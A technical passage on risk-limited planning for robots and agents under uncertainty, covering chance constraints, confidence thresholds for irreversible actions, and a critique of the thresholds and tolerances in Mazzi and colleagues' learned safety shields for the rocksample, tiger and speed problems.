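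Even a small risk per decision adds up over a run. In the speed problem, a run has 35 decisions, so a robot that drove fast every time at a risk of 3.7% would have at least one collision in about 73% of runs. In the battery problem, the path has roughly 6 to 12 stretches between stations. If the robot left every station at the highest risk the rule accepts, it would be stranded in about 6 to 12% of runs. The actual share should be lower, because a recently charged robot often leaves with far more energy than it needs.

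To make the best use of a limit on the risk of a whole run, a planner has to consider the run's total risk when it chooses each action. Dividing the limit equally among the actions is too strict. With a limit of 5% and 20 actions, each action could have a risk of at most 0.26%, and the robot could never drive fast, because doing so has a risk of 2.8% even on a clear stretch. Yet the robot could drive fast on one clear stretch and stay well within 5% if it took no other risks. A second fast stretch would raise the total to 5.5%, so the planner should choose only one, ideally the longest.

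### Planning within a limit for the whole run

Chance-constrained planning does this. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the probability of any failure during the run at or below a limit $\Delta$. It has to estimate the risk of everything that may follow an action as well as the risk of the action itself. If the immediate risk is $p$ and the risk of the rest of the run is $p'$, the total is

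$$p + (1-p)\,p'$$

if the two are independent. An action with an immediate risk of 2%, followed by a plan with a risk of 3%, has a total risk of 4.94%. It would pass a limit of 5%, but the same action followed by a plan with a risk of 4% would not.

Estimating $p'$ is the hard part. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to do it. The algorithm first runs many simulated episodes and labels each step by whether a failure occurred at that step or later. The network takes a summary of the belief at each step and learns to predict this label, the expected reward and the most promising actions. During planning, the tree search looks some steps ahead, uses the network's prediction for the rest of the run, and combines the risks with the formula above. It then chooses among the actions whose estimated total risk is within the limit.

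A fixed limit can rule out every action, as it can for a shield. Moss and colleagues therefore let the search adjust the limit at each belief. The limit rises by $\eta(1-\Delta)$ if the latest action tried has a risk above the current limit, and otherwise falls by $\eta\Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\Delta = 0.01$, one rise is as large as 99 falls. The algorithm also keeps the limit between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the available actions, so at least one action always passes. Like a relative shield, it can therefore accept a risk far above the stated limit if every option is dangerous.

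The algorithm was tested on three problems, with 100 runs of each. In the first, an agent has to work out where it is and stop at a goal, and stopping anywhere else is a failure. The second is avoiding collisions between aircraft, and the third is injecting carbon dioxide underground without a leak.

| Problem | Limit | Failures | Failures with a fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at a goal | 1% | 1% | 66% |
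| Aircraft collisions | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Surprisingly, a limit the search can loosen led to fewer failures than a fixed one. Moss and colleagues explain that a fixed limit ignores the outcomes of the agent's actions. The scoring formula suggests a more specific reason. An action above the limit scores zero, so when every action is above a fixed limit, the safest scores the same as the most dangerous.

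The network was also essential. Without it, the same search failed in 32% of the aircraft runs and in every carbon dioxide run.

The match between limits and results is encouraging, but 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1% limit, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Moss and colleagues also acknowledge that the adjustments may cause deviations from the target.

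The ConstrainedZero paper compares its planner with a version that subtracts a penalty for failures and has no limit on the failure rate. On the first problem, ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than this version did with any of the penalties tried, which ranged from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero also doesn't require a search for the right penalty, because the designer sets the acceptable failure rate directly.

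Chakraborty and colleagues' model checker also enforces a limit on the whole run, but it computes the risk exactly, whereas ConstrainedZero only estimates it.

### Averages over possible futures

A chance constraint on the whole run limits the average risk over everything the agent might observe along the way. Suppose a robot is about to enter a tunnel. Half the time, its next sensor reading will show that the tunnel is safe. The other half, the robot will be inside with a 10% risk of a collision. The average risk is 5%, so a 5% chance constraint permits the move, even though the robot may soon face twice that risk.

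Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object to this averaging and propose a limit with two parameters, $\delta$ and $\epsilon$. A sequence of future beliefs counts as safe if every belief in it gives a probability of at least $\delta$ of being in a safe state. The planner may choose an action only if the sequence that follows will be safe with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. With $\delta = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the robot may not enter the tunnel, because one of the two possible readings leads to a belief that is only 90% safe. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.5 would allow the robot to enter.

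This kind of limit can also save computation. If $\epsilon$ is 0, the planner can discard an action as soon as it finds one possible future that breaks the limit. In Zhitnikov and Indelman's simulations, the new planners were much faster than a chance-constrained one and avoided collisions equally well. An older chance-constrained algorithm, RAO*, partly avoids the averaging by applying the limit again from each later belief. However, they point out that RAO*'s quick test for discarding actions can miss some that violate the limit, so the planner has to check the remaining actions separately.

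A rule-based shield does not average over future readings this way, because it waits for the real reading and then tests the resulting belief. However, it may intervene too late. A shield that limits only the next action might let the robot into the tunnel and then block the dangerous move when turning back may no longer be possible.

### Choosing a limit

A limit on the risk of each action suits a system that keeps operating, such as a warehouse robot, because a limit on total risk would first require someone to define a run, for instance as one delivery or one day. Applying a per-action limit also takes only the current belief and a model of the action's effects, so an engineer can check any decision in a trace without reconstructing the rest of the plan.

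A limit on the whole run is more useful when a single failure ends the mission. The operator of a space probe cares about the probability that the probe survives, and would accept one risky manoeuvre if the rest of the journey were safe. Moss and colleagues note that requirements in aviation and finance often specify a target failure probability, which translates directly into $\Delta$.

Neither limit accounts for the severity of a failure, so a scratch and a wreck both count as one collision. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) discusses measures that account for severity, such as conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. When the robot drives fast on the clear 1.4-metre stretch, the worst 5% of outcomes are the 2.8% in which it collides and ends with −95.8, plus another 2.2% in which it earns 4.2.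 Their average is about −52, compared with 1.4 for driving slowly. If the penalty for a collision were 1,000, the average would fall to about −556, while the risk of the action would still be 2.8%.

Such a measure makes planning harder. Ahmadi and colleagues explain that an optimal policy may need infinite memory in a POMDP and that finding one is undecidable, so they look for controllers with a fixed amount of memory and improve them step by step. The resulting guarantee is also harder to explain than "never more than a 5% chance of a collision".

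A designer could limit both the total risk of a run and the risk of each action. For example, a planner could keep the total risk of a mission below 5% while a shield blocked any action with a risk above 2%, so that no single action could use up the whole 5%. Mazzi and colleagues call the relationship between their rules and chance-constrained planning "not trivial" and leave it for future work.

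## How sure an agent should be before an irreversible action

A designer who writes a confidence threshold or risk limit into a template still has to choose its value. For an irreversible action, the designer can base a starting threshold on the rewards. The threshold is usually higher if the agent can gather more evidence before acting.

### Irreversible or merely costly

An action is irreversible if no later action can undo its effects. An action that leads to a large penalty may still be easy to undo. Suppose a rover loses 1 point per move and drives ten cells the wrong way. Driving back brings the total loss to 20 points, twice the standard penalty for sampling a worthless rock, but the rover is back where it started and no rock has changed. Sampling a rock takes less time but changes the rock permanently.

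For practical purposes, an action is reversible if the agent can afterwards return to a situation with the same options. Listening at the tiger's doors is reversible in this sense, but opening a door is not. Taken literally, the definition would make every action irreversible, because an agent can't get back the time an action takes.

An irreversible action is not necessarily harmful, since the agent has to open a door to collect the treasure. Rocksample is a fairly mild case, because a rover that samples a worthless rock loses points but can still visit all the other rocks. A real rover might also use up a drill bit or a sample tube, which a designer could represent with a larger penalty.

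### The break-even confidence

Let $g$ be the gain if the action turns out well, $l$ the loss if it turns out badly, and $p$ the agent's confidence in a good outcome. The expected reward for acting now is

$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

Setting this to zero and solving for $p$ gives the break-even confidence:

$$p_0 = \frac{l}{g+l}$$

For a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, the confidence threshold is 10/20 = 0.5. For a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, it is 100/110, about 0.909. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so multiplying all rewards by ten does not change it.

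| Confidence | Expected reward, penalty 10 | Expected reward, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | −45 |
| 0.80 | 6 | −12 |
| 0.835 | 6.7 | −8.2 |
| 0.909 | 8.2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 |

With the larger penalty, each percentage point of confidence changes the expected reward by 1.1 points, so errors in the belief can turn an expected gain into a loss. At a stated confidence of 0.92, a rover's expected reward for sampling a rock is 1.2. If only 85% of such rocks are valuable, the rover loses 6.5 per sample on average.

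The same formula shows why reversible steps need less evidence. Suppose a rover that loses 1 point per move considers driving to a rock two cells away. If the rock turns out to be worthless on arrival, the rover can drive back, for a total loss of 4 points. If the rock is valuable, the rover's net gain is 8 points. The break-even confidence for setting off is therefore 4/(4 + 8), or one third. The rover can start the trip on weak evidence, as long as it requires strong evidence before it samples.

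### Why break-even can be too low

At the break-even confidence, acting now has an expected reward of zero, the same as never acting. But an agent with a sensor can also take another reading before deciding. The argument for a higher threshold depends on four premises about this option.

First, waiting must keep the choice open. A rover can check a rock and then decide whether to sample it, but once it has sampled the rock, a reading comes too late to affect that decision. Irreversibility matters here because if the rover could put the rock back and recover its penalty, it could sample first and check later.

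To be useful, another reading must also be able to change the decision. Suppose the agent at the tiger's doors is 97% confident and can listen only once more, with hearing that is right 60% of the time. A sound that contradicted its belief would lower its confidence to about 95.5%, which is still above the break-even point. The agent would open the same door whatever it heard, so listening again would not help.

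Third, the agent must be able to get information without taking the action. If five rocks are either all valuable or all worthless and the rover has no sensor, sampling one reveals the type of the other four. The rover earns 50 in total if the rocks are good, and loses 100 once and stops if they are bad. Without discounting, the break-even confidence for the first sample falls from 0.909 to 100/150, about 0.67, so the ability to learn is a reason to act sooner in this case.

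Finally, the reading's expected benefit must exceed the penalties for taking it and for the delay. Without those penalties, the reading can never lower the expected reward, because the agent can always ignore it. At the break-even confidence, acting has an expected reward of zero, so waiting is better whenever a penalty-free reading might change the decision.

In rocksample, a check made on the rock itself is exact and has no direct cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$, a rover that checks first and samples only a good rock expects $\gamma p g$. Sampling at once is better only if

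$$p > \frac{l}{l + (1-\gamma)\,g}$$

This is the break-even formula with the gain replaced by the small part of it lost to the delay. For $\gamma = 0.95$, the threshold is 0.952 with a penalty of 10 and 0.995 with a penalty of 100. Without the option of one more check, the threshold for a penalty of 10 would be 0.5.

The delay also postpones the rest of the run. If everything after this rock is worth $W$, the threshold becomes

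$$\frac{l}{l + (1-\gamma)(g + \gamma W)}$$

The formula accounts for the step a rover saves by not sampling a rock it finds worthless. With $W = 20$, about what Silver and Veness's planner earned in a whole run, the thresholds fall to 0.873 and 0.986, still well above break-even.

### One more sound from the tiger

In the tiger problem, readings are never exact, so the agent has to decide when it has heard enough. Assume that opening a door ends the episode and that the discount factor is 0.95. After two more sounds from one side than from the other, the agent is 0.970 sure where the treasure is. Opening the door is worth

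$$0.970 \times 10 - 0.030 \times 100 \approx 6.7$$

Now suppose the agent listens once more. With probability 0.829, the new sound matches the earlier ones and raises its confidence to 0.9945, where opening is worth 9.40. With probability 0.171, the sound contradicts them and the confidence falls back to 0.85. Opening there would lose 6.5 on average, but the agent can keep listening, and if it then opens at the next lead of two, its position is worth 4.53. The value of listening is therefore

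$$-1 + 0.95\,(0.829 \times 9.40 + 0.171 \times 4.53) \approx 7.1$$

So the agent should wait, even though its confidence is well above the break-even point of 0.909. An agent that requires a lead of three every time does slightly better still, at about 7.2.

| Lead | Confidence | Open now | Listen, then act as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
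| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

At a lead of three, opening is the better choice. Most of the risk of loss is gone, and listening for another sound would still subtract 1 point and reduce the value of everything that follows by 5%. If the confidence could take any value, opening and listening again would be equally good at about 0.976.

A lower threshold reduces listening but increases errors. An agent that requires a lead of two listens 2.7 times on average and picks the wrong door in 3.0% of episodes. Requiring a lead of three raises the average to 4.2 listens and cuts the error rate to 0.5%. Before discounting, the higher threshold gains about 2.7 points from fewer errors and loses about 1.6 points from extra listening.

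### Where the argument comes from

The tiger policy is an example of a procedure that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, partly for inspecting military supplies, and published in 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. An inspector tests items from a batch one at a time, rather than testing a fixed number. After each item, the inspector computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the batch is bad, divided by their probability if it is good. The inspector rejects the batch if the ratio rises above an upper limit, accepts it if the ratio falls below a lower one, and otherwise tests another item.

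If the inspector tolerates an error rate of $\alpha$ for rejecting a good batch and $\beta$ for accepting a bad one, the upper limit is approximately $(1-\beta)/\alpha$. In the tiger problem, a lead of two sounds gives a ratio of $(0.85/0.15)^2 \approx 32$, or an error rate of 3% on each side. An agent that stops at this lead hears 2.7 sounds on average, while one that always listened the same number of times and followed the majority would need five to do as well. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than one that stops at such limits.

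An inspector can set Wald's limits using either acceptable error rates or losses assigned to errors and observations. With assigned losses, the inspector compares the expected loss from stopping now with the expected loss from continuing, as in the table above. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick worked out this comparison for general sequential decisions in 1949.

Arrow returned to the subject with Anthony Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered a natural area that a planner could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, and the value of preserving the area is uncertain but will become clearer with time. If the planner replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages and compares costs and benefits as if nothing more could be learned, they will develop too readily. Preserving the area has an additional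 value, later known as quasi-option value, because it lets the planner decide whether to develop after learning more. This is true even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

Suppose a rover stands on a rock that is 92% likely to be valuable, and the penalty for sampling a bad rock is 100. Sampling now is worth 1.2, so a rover that considered only the averages would go ahead. Checking first and then sampling only a good rock is worth $0.95 \times 0.92 \times 10 \approx 8.7$, so sampling now would give up about 7.5 points.

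The effect does not depend on caution, which matters for shields. A designer might raise a threshold because failures are unacceptable, or because taking another reading increases expected reward. A planner that maximises expected reward already accounts for the second reason if it searches well enough, so a rule learned from a good planner should inherit the higher threshold. A planner with too little time to search may not find the benefit of another reading, in which case the learned rule won't reflect it either.

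### When waiting costs too much

An agent can also lose by waiting. It can take readings it doesn't need, miss an opportunity, or run down its battery while it decides. The tiger problem shows how large these losses must be before they outweigh the benefit of waiting.

The choice depends partly on the penalty for each reading. With everything else unchanged, opening at a confidence of 0.970 becomes better than waiting once that penalty exceeds about 1.36 points. At the original penalty of 1 point, waiting was better by a fairly small margin.

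The opportunity may also lapse while the agent waits. Suppose that each time the agent listens, there is a 5% chance that someone removes both the tiger and the treasure and the episode ends with nothing. The value of listening once more then falls to just under 6.7, and the agent might as well open the door. A greater risk would make opening clearly better.

Listening again also delays other work. In Kaelbling and colleagues' original problem, as in Mazzi's, opening a door starts a new game. A new game is worth about 19.4 points, and each further sound postpones it. With the new game counted, opening at a confidence of 0.970 is worth 25.1 points and listening 24.4. The confidence at which the two are equal falls from 0.976 to 0.960. Because the agent's actual confidence jumps from 0.85 to 0.970, this small shift changes the best policy from opening at a lead of three to opening at a lead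 of two.

The threshold of 0.966 that Mazzi and colleagues learned from a faulty planner therefore suits the game with restarts. But their recorded runs seem to end when the first door is opened, since the 1,000 runs in that trace contain only 2,659 steps, although each run could last 10. If so, a policy that waited for a lead of three would have earned about half a point more per run than the policy they used to judge which decisions were correct.

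The floor of 0.9 in the tiger template is slightly below break-even, since opening a door at that confidence loses 1 point on average. It did no harm because the agent almost never holds a belief between 0.85 and 0.970. The floor had much more influence in rocksample.

### The rule for sampling a rock

In full, the template that Mazzi and colleagues wrote for rocksample is

$$\text{sample} \iff \bigvee_{r}\big(\text{pos} = \text{pos}_r \,\land\, \lnot\,\text{collected}(r) \,\land\, \Pr(r \text{ valuable}) \ge u\big), \qquad \text{where } u \ge 0.8$$

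The large $\bigvee$ means "for at least one rock $r$". The rover should sample if and only if it is standing on a rock, has not sampled that rock earlier in the run, and is at least $u$ confident that the rock is valuable. To check whether the rover has already sampled a rock, the program searches the earlier steps of the run for a sampling action at the same position. The only blank is $u$, and the expert requires it to be at least 0.8.

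The researchers generated traces with eight numbers of particles, from $2^{11}$ to $2^{18}$, and used the same number of simulations each time. The lowest setting has as many particles as there are combinations of good and bad rocks. Mazzi's thesis reports the thresholds the solver found from the same template without the floor. Where both works report average returns without a shield, the figures are identical, so the traces are apparently the same.

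| Particles | $u$ with floor | Unsafe samples | Unnecessary checks | $u$ without floor | Unsafe samples | Unnecessary checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 ($2^{18}$) | 0.835 | 0 | 1 | 0.835 | 0 | 1 |
| 131,072 ($2^{17}$) | 0.818 | 0 | 4 | 0.818 | 0 | 4 |
| 65,536 ($2^{16}$) | 0.827 | 0 | 3 | 0.827 | 0 | 3 |
| 32,768 ($2^{15}$) | 0.800 | 0 | 7 | 0.79 | 0 | 8 |
| 16,384 ($2^{14}$) | 0.801 | 15 | 0 | 0.797 | 5 | 2 |
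| 8,192 ($2^{13}$) | 0.800 | 35 | 1 | 0.708 | 7 | 7 |
| 4,096 ($2^{12}$) | 0.800 | 135 | 0 | 0.620 | 58 | 5 |
| 2,048 ($2^{11}$) | 0.801 | 237 | 1 | 0.627 | 70 | 39 |

Unsafe samples are again those the rover took with confidence below $u$. A check is unnecessary if the rover's confidence was already above $u$ and the rule would have had it sample.

Mazzi and colleagues conclude that a planner with more particles requires more confidence before it samples. The results without the floor support this, since the required confidence rises from about 0.62 to 0.835. With the floor, it ranges only from 0.800 to 0.835, and good and bad planners differ mostly in the number of unsafe samples instead.

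Those counts depend heavily on the threshold. With 2,048 particles, the same behaviour produces 70 unsafe samples under one rule and 237 under the other. With 16,384 particles, raising the threshold from 0.797 to 0.801 triples the count from 5 to 15. The zeros in the upper rows don't mean that every sample had a positive expected reward, because expected reward depends on the penalty.

### Which penalty did the planner face?

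With the penalty of 100 that Mazzi and colleagues state, the floor is hard to defend. The rule would permit sampling at a confidence of 0.8, which loses $0.2 \times 100 - 0.8 \times 10 = 12$ points on average. Sampling at the best planner's threshold of 0.835 still loses about 8. With a penalty of 10, sampling at 0.8 gains 6 points on average, and the floor is far above the break-even point of 0.5.

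The published descriptions give different values for the penalty. Mazzi's thesis gives 10 when it introduces the problem, 100 in the formal reward definition a few lines later, and 10 again in a later chapter. Meli and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, use 10, as does a separate implementation documented in *problems.rocksample package*, which has no penalty for moves or checks. The XPOMCP code is public, and the constant in its simulator would show which value was used.

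The results are more consistent with a penalty of 10 than 100. With 262,144 simulations per decision, the planner sampled at confidences as low as 0.835. If the penalty had been 100, checking first would have been better by roughly 15 points, a gap that a search of that size should easily detect. If it was 10, the gap was less than half a point, which the search could plausibly miss.

The worst planner's returns are also too high for the penalty to have been 100. With 2,048 particles, the rover took 237 unsafe samples in 100 runs, all at confidences below about 0.8. If its beliefs were accurate, at least 47 of those rocks were worthless. Before discounting, penalties of 100 would have subtracted an average of at least 47 points per run, while the valuable rocks among the 237 would have added at most 19. Yet the rover's average discounted return was 8.83.

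The variation between runs is also too small for a penalty of 100. Such a penalty after 20 steps lowers a run's discounted return by about 36 points. With about 47 such penalties spread over 100 runs, the average return would have a standard error of more than 2, but Mazzi and colleagues report a spread of only 0.80. The planner's penalty was therefore probably 10, and the article's figure of 100 is probably a mistake, perhaps taken from the penalty for leaving the grid by the wrong edge.

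### Did the data or the expert set the threshold?

For the three largest numbers of particles, the threshold is the same with and without the floor, so the traces determined it. For the other five, the solver's value was lower without the floor, which raised it to 0.800 or just above. The increase was only 0.01 with 32,768 particles, but 0.18 with 4,096. The floor also made the rules fit the traces less well. With 2,048 particles, the number of decisions that contradict the rule rose from 109 to 238.

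A hard clause should work this way, but as a result a threshold of 0.800 reveals very little about the planner. Someone who saw only the rules with a floor might conclude that planners of very different quality all require a confidence of about 0.8.

Even the three thresholds that came from data may reflect the sensor more than a careful weighing of risk. If the sensor's half-efficiency distance is 20 cells, a common setting, one good reading raises the confidence in a rock from 0.5 to 0.83 when taken from 12 cells away, and to 0.81 when taken from the opposite corner of the grid. The learned thresholds of 0.818 to 0.835 would then be about the lowest confidence a rover has after one good reading from far away. The floor of 0.8 would permit sampling after one good reading from anywhere on the grid.

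Mazzi's other rules for these traces fit this explanation. The rover checked rocks from up to 12.7 cells away and never moved north or south only to get a better reading. Mazzi attributes this to checks carrying no penalty. A built-in heuristic also counts how often the rover has checked a rock and how many readings were good, but ignores how far away the rover was. After a certain number of checks, the heuristic stops favouring more, even if the rover made them all from far away.

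A planner like this tends to skip the exact check when it reaches a rock. The column of "unnecessary" checks treats skipping as correct, but the calculation above suggests that checking is worthwhile at 0.84, even with a penalty of 10, unless the rest of the run is worth more than about 30 points. The few checks the planner made above its threshold may therefore have been among its better decisions.

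More data would not fix this, because it would only help locate the point at which the planner starts to sample, without showing whether the planner should start there. The active version of XPOMCP, which steers the planner towards borderline beliefs, met its stopping criterion for the sampling threshold with 30 runs.

For the latter, a designer needs to know the rewards, how accurate the next reading will be and how much the delay reduces the total reward. With a penalty of 10, an exact check on the spot and a future worth 20 points, the threshold is about 87%, close to the 90% that Meli and colleagues' program learned with the same penalty. With a penalty of 100, it is about 99%. If the expert had set the floor at either value, the floor would have overridden the planner's own threshold in all eight rows of the table.

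## When the threshold applied differs from the threshold written

A designer who wants a threshold of 0.90 can write it into a template as a hard clause, and the solver will never return a lower one. But the clause constrains only the number in the rule, so the shield built from that rule may still permit an action whose real chance of success is 0.80, or even 0.67.

### What the tolerance lets through

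Mazzi and colleagues set the tolerance of their shields at a Hellinger distance of 0.10, so an action can break its rule slightly and still pass. A distance of 0.10 has no obvious meaning in percentage points, but the conversion is easy when there are only two outcomes. If the written threshold is $u$, the nearest belief that satisfies the rule is $u$ itself, and a lower confidence $p$ lies at a distance of

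$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sqrt{p\,u} - \sqrt{(1-p)(1-u)}}$$

Setting this to 0.10 and solving for $p$ gives the lowest confidence at which the shield still permits the action.

| Written threshold | Lowest confidence permitted | Written risk | Risk permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 20% | 32% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 5% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 1% | 5.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0% | 2% |

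The tolerance distorts strict thresholds the most. It raises a written risk of 20% by about half, but a written risk of 1% almost sixfold. With a tolerance of 0.10, no written threshold can make the shield require more than 98% confidence. A rover with an exact sensor and a penalty of 100 should have about 99% confidence before it samples, so its designer would need a smaller tolerance.

To enforce a minimum of 0.90, the designer would have to write about 0.97. It seems simpler to apply the tolerance only to numbers learned from traces and to check the expert's limit exactly. The published procedure applies the tolerance to both.

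In the tiger problem, the tolerance lowers the learned threshold of 0.966 to about 0.90. This does no harm, because the agent's confidence almost never falls between 0.85 and 0.970.

In rocksample, a threshold of 0.80 should let through samples at confidences down to 0.68, but the published runs don't show this. As the number of particles fell from 16,384 to 2,048, the shield blocked 15, 35, 135 and 237 actions, exactly the numbers of unsafe samples in the traces without a shield. Mazzi and colleagues also report that the shielded rover never took an unsafe sample.

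This is odd, because many of the unsafe samples were near misses. With 8,192 particles, 35 samples fell below 0.80 but only 7 fell below 0.708, the threshold the solver found without a floor. The other 28 were well within the tolerance, and the shield should have permitted them.

One possible explanation is that the program measures the distance over all 2,048 combinations of good and bad rocks. A reference belief would then have to resemble the rover's belief about all eleven rocks, which a random one hardly ever does, so the tolerance would have no effect. Another possible explanation is that the published counts come from the original traces. If they came from runs with the shield on, four identical totals would be a remarkable coincidence, because a rover that the shield has blocked goes on to do something else.

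In the speed problem, the published distances roughly match those computed from only the three probabilities for the current segment, so the tolerance should matter there. For example, the shield would permit driving fast at the recorded belief 0.041 from the rule, although the risk there is just over 5%.

### A limit checked at a single belief

The speed rule has a larger gap that doesn't depend on the tolerance. Its hard clause tests the 5% limit only at the belief where both conditions just hold, with a probability of 91.0% for "clear" and 1.1% for "heavily obstructed". The risk there is 3.7%, though Mazzi and colleagues print 3.3%. They call this the worst case because "clear" is as unlikely as possible and "heavily obstructed" as likely as possible. That would be correct if the rule required both conditions, but it requires only one, so the other probability can take any value.

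| Clear | Light | Heavy | Condition that holds | Risk of driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.910 | 0.079 | 0.011 | both | 3.7% |
| 0.910 | 0 | 0.090 | clear enough | 4.8% |
| 0 | 0.989 | 0.011 | heavy obstruction unlikely | 11.2% |

A robot that is almost certain the way is lightly obstructed may therefore drive fast at more than twice the stated limit.

Such beliefs are unlikely to arise with the robot's present sensor, which can barely distinguish light from heavy obstruction. It reports obstacles 79% of the time when obstruction is light and 86% when it is heavy. Ruling out heavy obstruction takes several readings of "no obstacles", and these raise the probability of "clear" even faster. If the robot starts with equal probabilities, no sequence of up to eight readings brings "heavy" down to 1.1% while "clear" is still below 95%. The robot gets only four or five readings per segment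 on average.

The recorded beliefs are consistent with this. Among the rule violations that Mazzi and colleagues list, the lowest probability of heavy obstruction is 1.4%, in a case where the probability of "clear" is 82.6%.

Improving the robot could create this gap. A camera that distinguished light from heavy obstruction, or a map showing that no segment was heavily obstructed, would make beliefs like the one in the last row common. The old rule would then permit high speed where it should not.

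Requiring "clear" to have a probability of at least 76% whenever the robot relies on the second condition would keep the risk below 5%. The shield could also compute the risk of the current belief at each step and compare it directly with 5%. This takes three multiplications and would also close the gap left by the tolerance.

### Too few particles for too many possibilities

Even a shield that applies the written threshold exactly compares it with an estimated belief. With 2,048 independent particles, the estimate for a rock that is 80% likely to be valuable will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points. An error this size would matter only when the belief is very close to the threshold.

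Each particle is a guess about all the rocks at once. The smallest setting, which Mazzi and colleagues call the "bare minimum", has an average of one particle for each of the 2,048 combinations of good and bad rocks. If the particles are random draws, about 37% of the combinations have no particle even before the rover moves.

The number of original draws behind the rover's belief then shrinks as the rover learns. Each update replaces the discarded particles with copies of the survivors, and copying a guess adds no information. Suppose the rover knows the exact values of five rocks. Only about one in 32 of the original particles had all five right, so its belief about the other six rocks is based on about 64 original draws, however many copies there are. The typical error at 80% is now five percentage points. Once the rover knows eight rocks, its belief about the rest is based on about eight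 draws, and the typical error is 14 points.

With 262,144 particles, about 8,192 draws would survive the first five rocks, and the typical error would be under half a point. These figures leave out the altered copies that Silver and Veness add to keep the particles varied. The copies prevent the set from collapsing but don't restore the correct probabilities.

At a threshold, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the rover meets many rocks that are really 75% likely to be valuable. With 64 draws, the estimate reaches 0.80 about one time in six, and the shield then permits sampling. When the estimate is too low, the shield blocks sampling, as it would have with an accurate estimate. The rocks it lets the rover sample are therefore overestimated more often than underestimated.

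The published counts can't reveal this problem, because Mazzi and colleagues used the planner's own particles to judge whether each sample was safe. A count of zero unsafe samples means only that the rover's own estimate was never below the threshold when it sampled a rock, so fewer than 80% of the sampled rocks may have been valuable.

### When 90% means 75%

Using more particles brings the estimate closer to what the model implies, but it doesn't correct errors in the model itself. An agent's confidence is calibrated if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

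A rover can become overconfident if it treats repeated readings as independent. Suppose it checks a rock from the half-efficiency distance, where its sensor is right 75% of the time. One good reading raises the odds that the rock is valuable from 1:1 to 3:1. A second raises them to 9:1, a confidence of 0.90, but only if the errors in the two readings are independent. If a shadow on the rock caused a wrong reading the first time, it will probably cause another. If the second reading just repeats the first, it adds no information, and the real probability is still 75%.

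With a threshold of 0.90, one permitted sample in four would then be bad, where the designer expected at most one in ten. If a good sample gains 10 points and a bad one loses 100, a sample at this threshold loses 17.5 points on average, instead of the 1 point implied by the rover's confidence. If a bad sample loses only 10 points, the average is a gain of 5 instead of 8.

If the model counts all its evidence twice in this way, real odds of 9:1 appear as 81:1, and the designer would need a threshold of about 0.988 to get a real probability of 90%. The tolerance widens the gap by letting a stated confidence of 0.80 satisfy a written threshold of 0.90. That confidence corresponds to stated odds of 4:1 but real odds of 2:1, a probability of 67%.

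To detect miscalibration, an engineer can group past decisions by stated confidence and count how many turned out well. If only 75 of 100 decisions at a stated 90% turned out well, the model is clearly overconfident. Strict thresholds are harder to check, because even 300 decisions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%.

The outcomes also have to come from the real environment. Mazzi and colleagues tested their shields in the same simulators the planner used. The model's probabilities are correct by construction in such a test, so the test can't show what a shield does when they are wrong.

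### Giving each error rate a range

Scarbro and Mangal's shield allows for a wrong model by using a range for each error rate, which they compute from labelled data. If a camera system misreads 10 of 100 labelled images, an exact 95% interval for its error rate is about 4.9% to 17.6%. With 100 errors in 1,000 images, the interval narrows to about 8.2% to 12.0%.

All the intervals have to be correct at once. A system with 15 possible positions and 15 possible outputs has 225 rates to estimate. To be 95% sure of all of them, the designer needs about 99.98% confidence in each, which makes every interval wider.

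A small example from Scarbro and Mangal shows how the ranges affect a decision. The agent is in one of two states, and a certain action is safe only in state 1. The agent's belief in state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives an observation that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new belief is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.538$$

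In the best case, the belief is 0.871. With a threshold of 0.6, the shield blocks the action because the worst-case belief is below that. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would compute a belief of 0.727 and permit the action. By the same arithmetic, an agent that used the midpoints would reach a confidence of 0.90 after three such observations, while the cautious agent would need five.

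The ranges cover errors that come from having too little data, but not changes in the error rates beyond the width of the intervals. If all the labelled images show a dry taxiway, the intervals may be much too optimistic in fog, and more images from dry days would only make them narrower.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictor's single answer into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. It works even if the predictor's own probabilities are badly calibrated. A designer who wants 95% coverage would proceed as follows:

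1. Set aside some labelled examples that the predictor did not see in training, say 99 of them.
2. Give each a score for how poorly the prediction fits the true answer.
3. Take the 95th smallest score as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling among the lowest 95. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples would not change their joint probability. The guarantee holds even with a poor predictor, but the prediction sets are larger.

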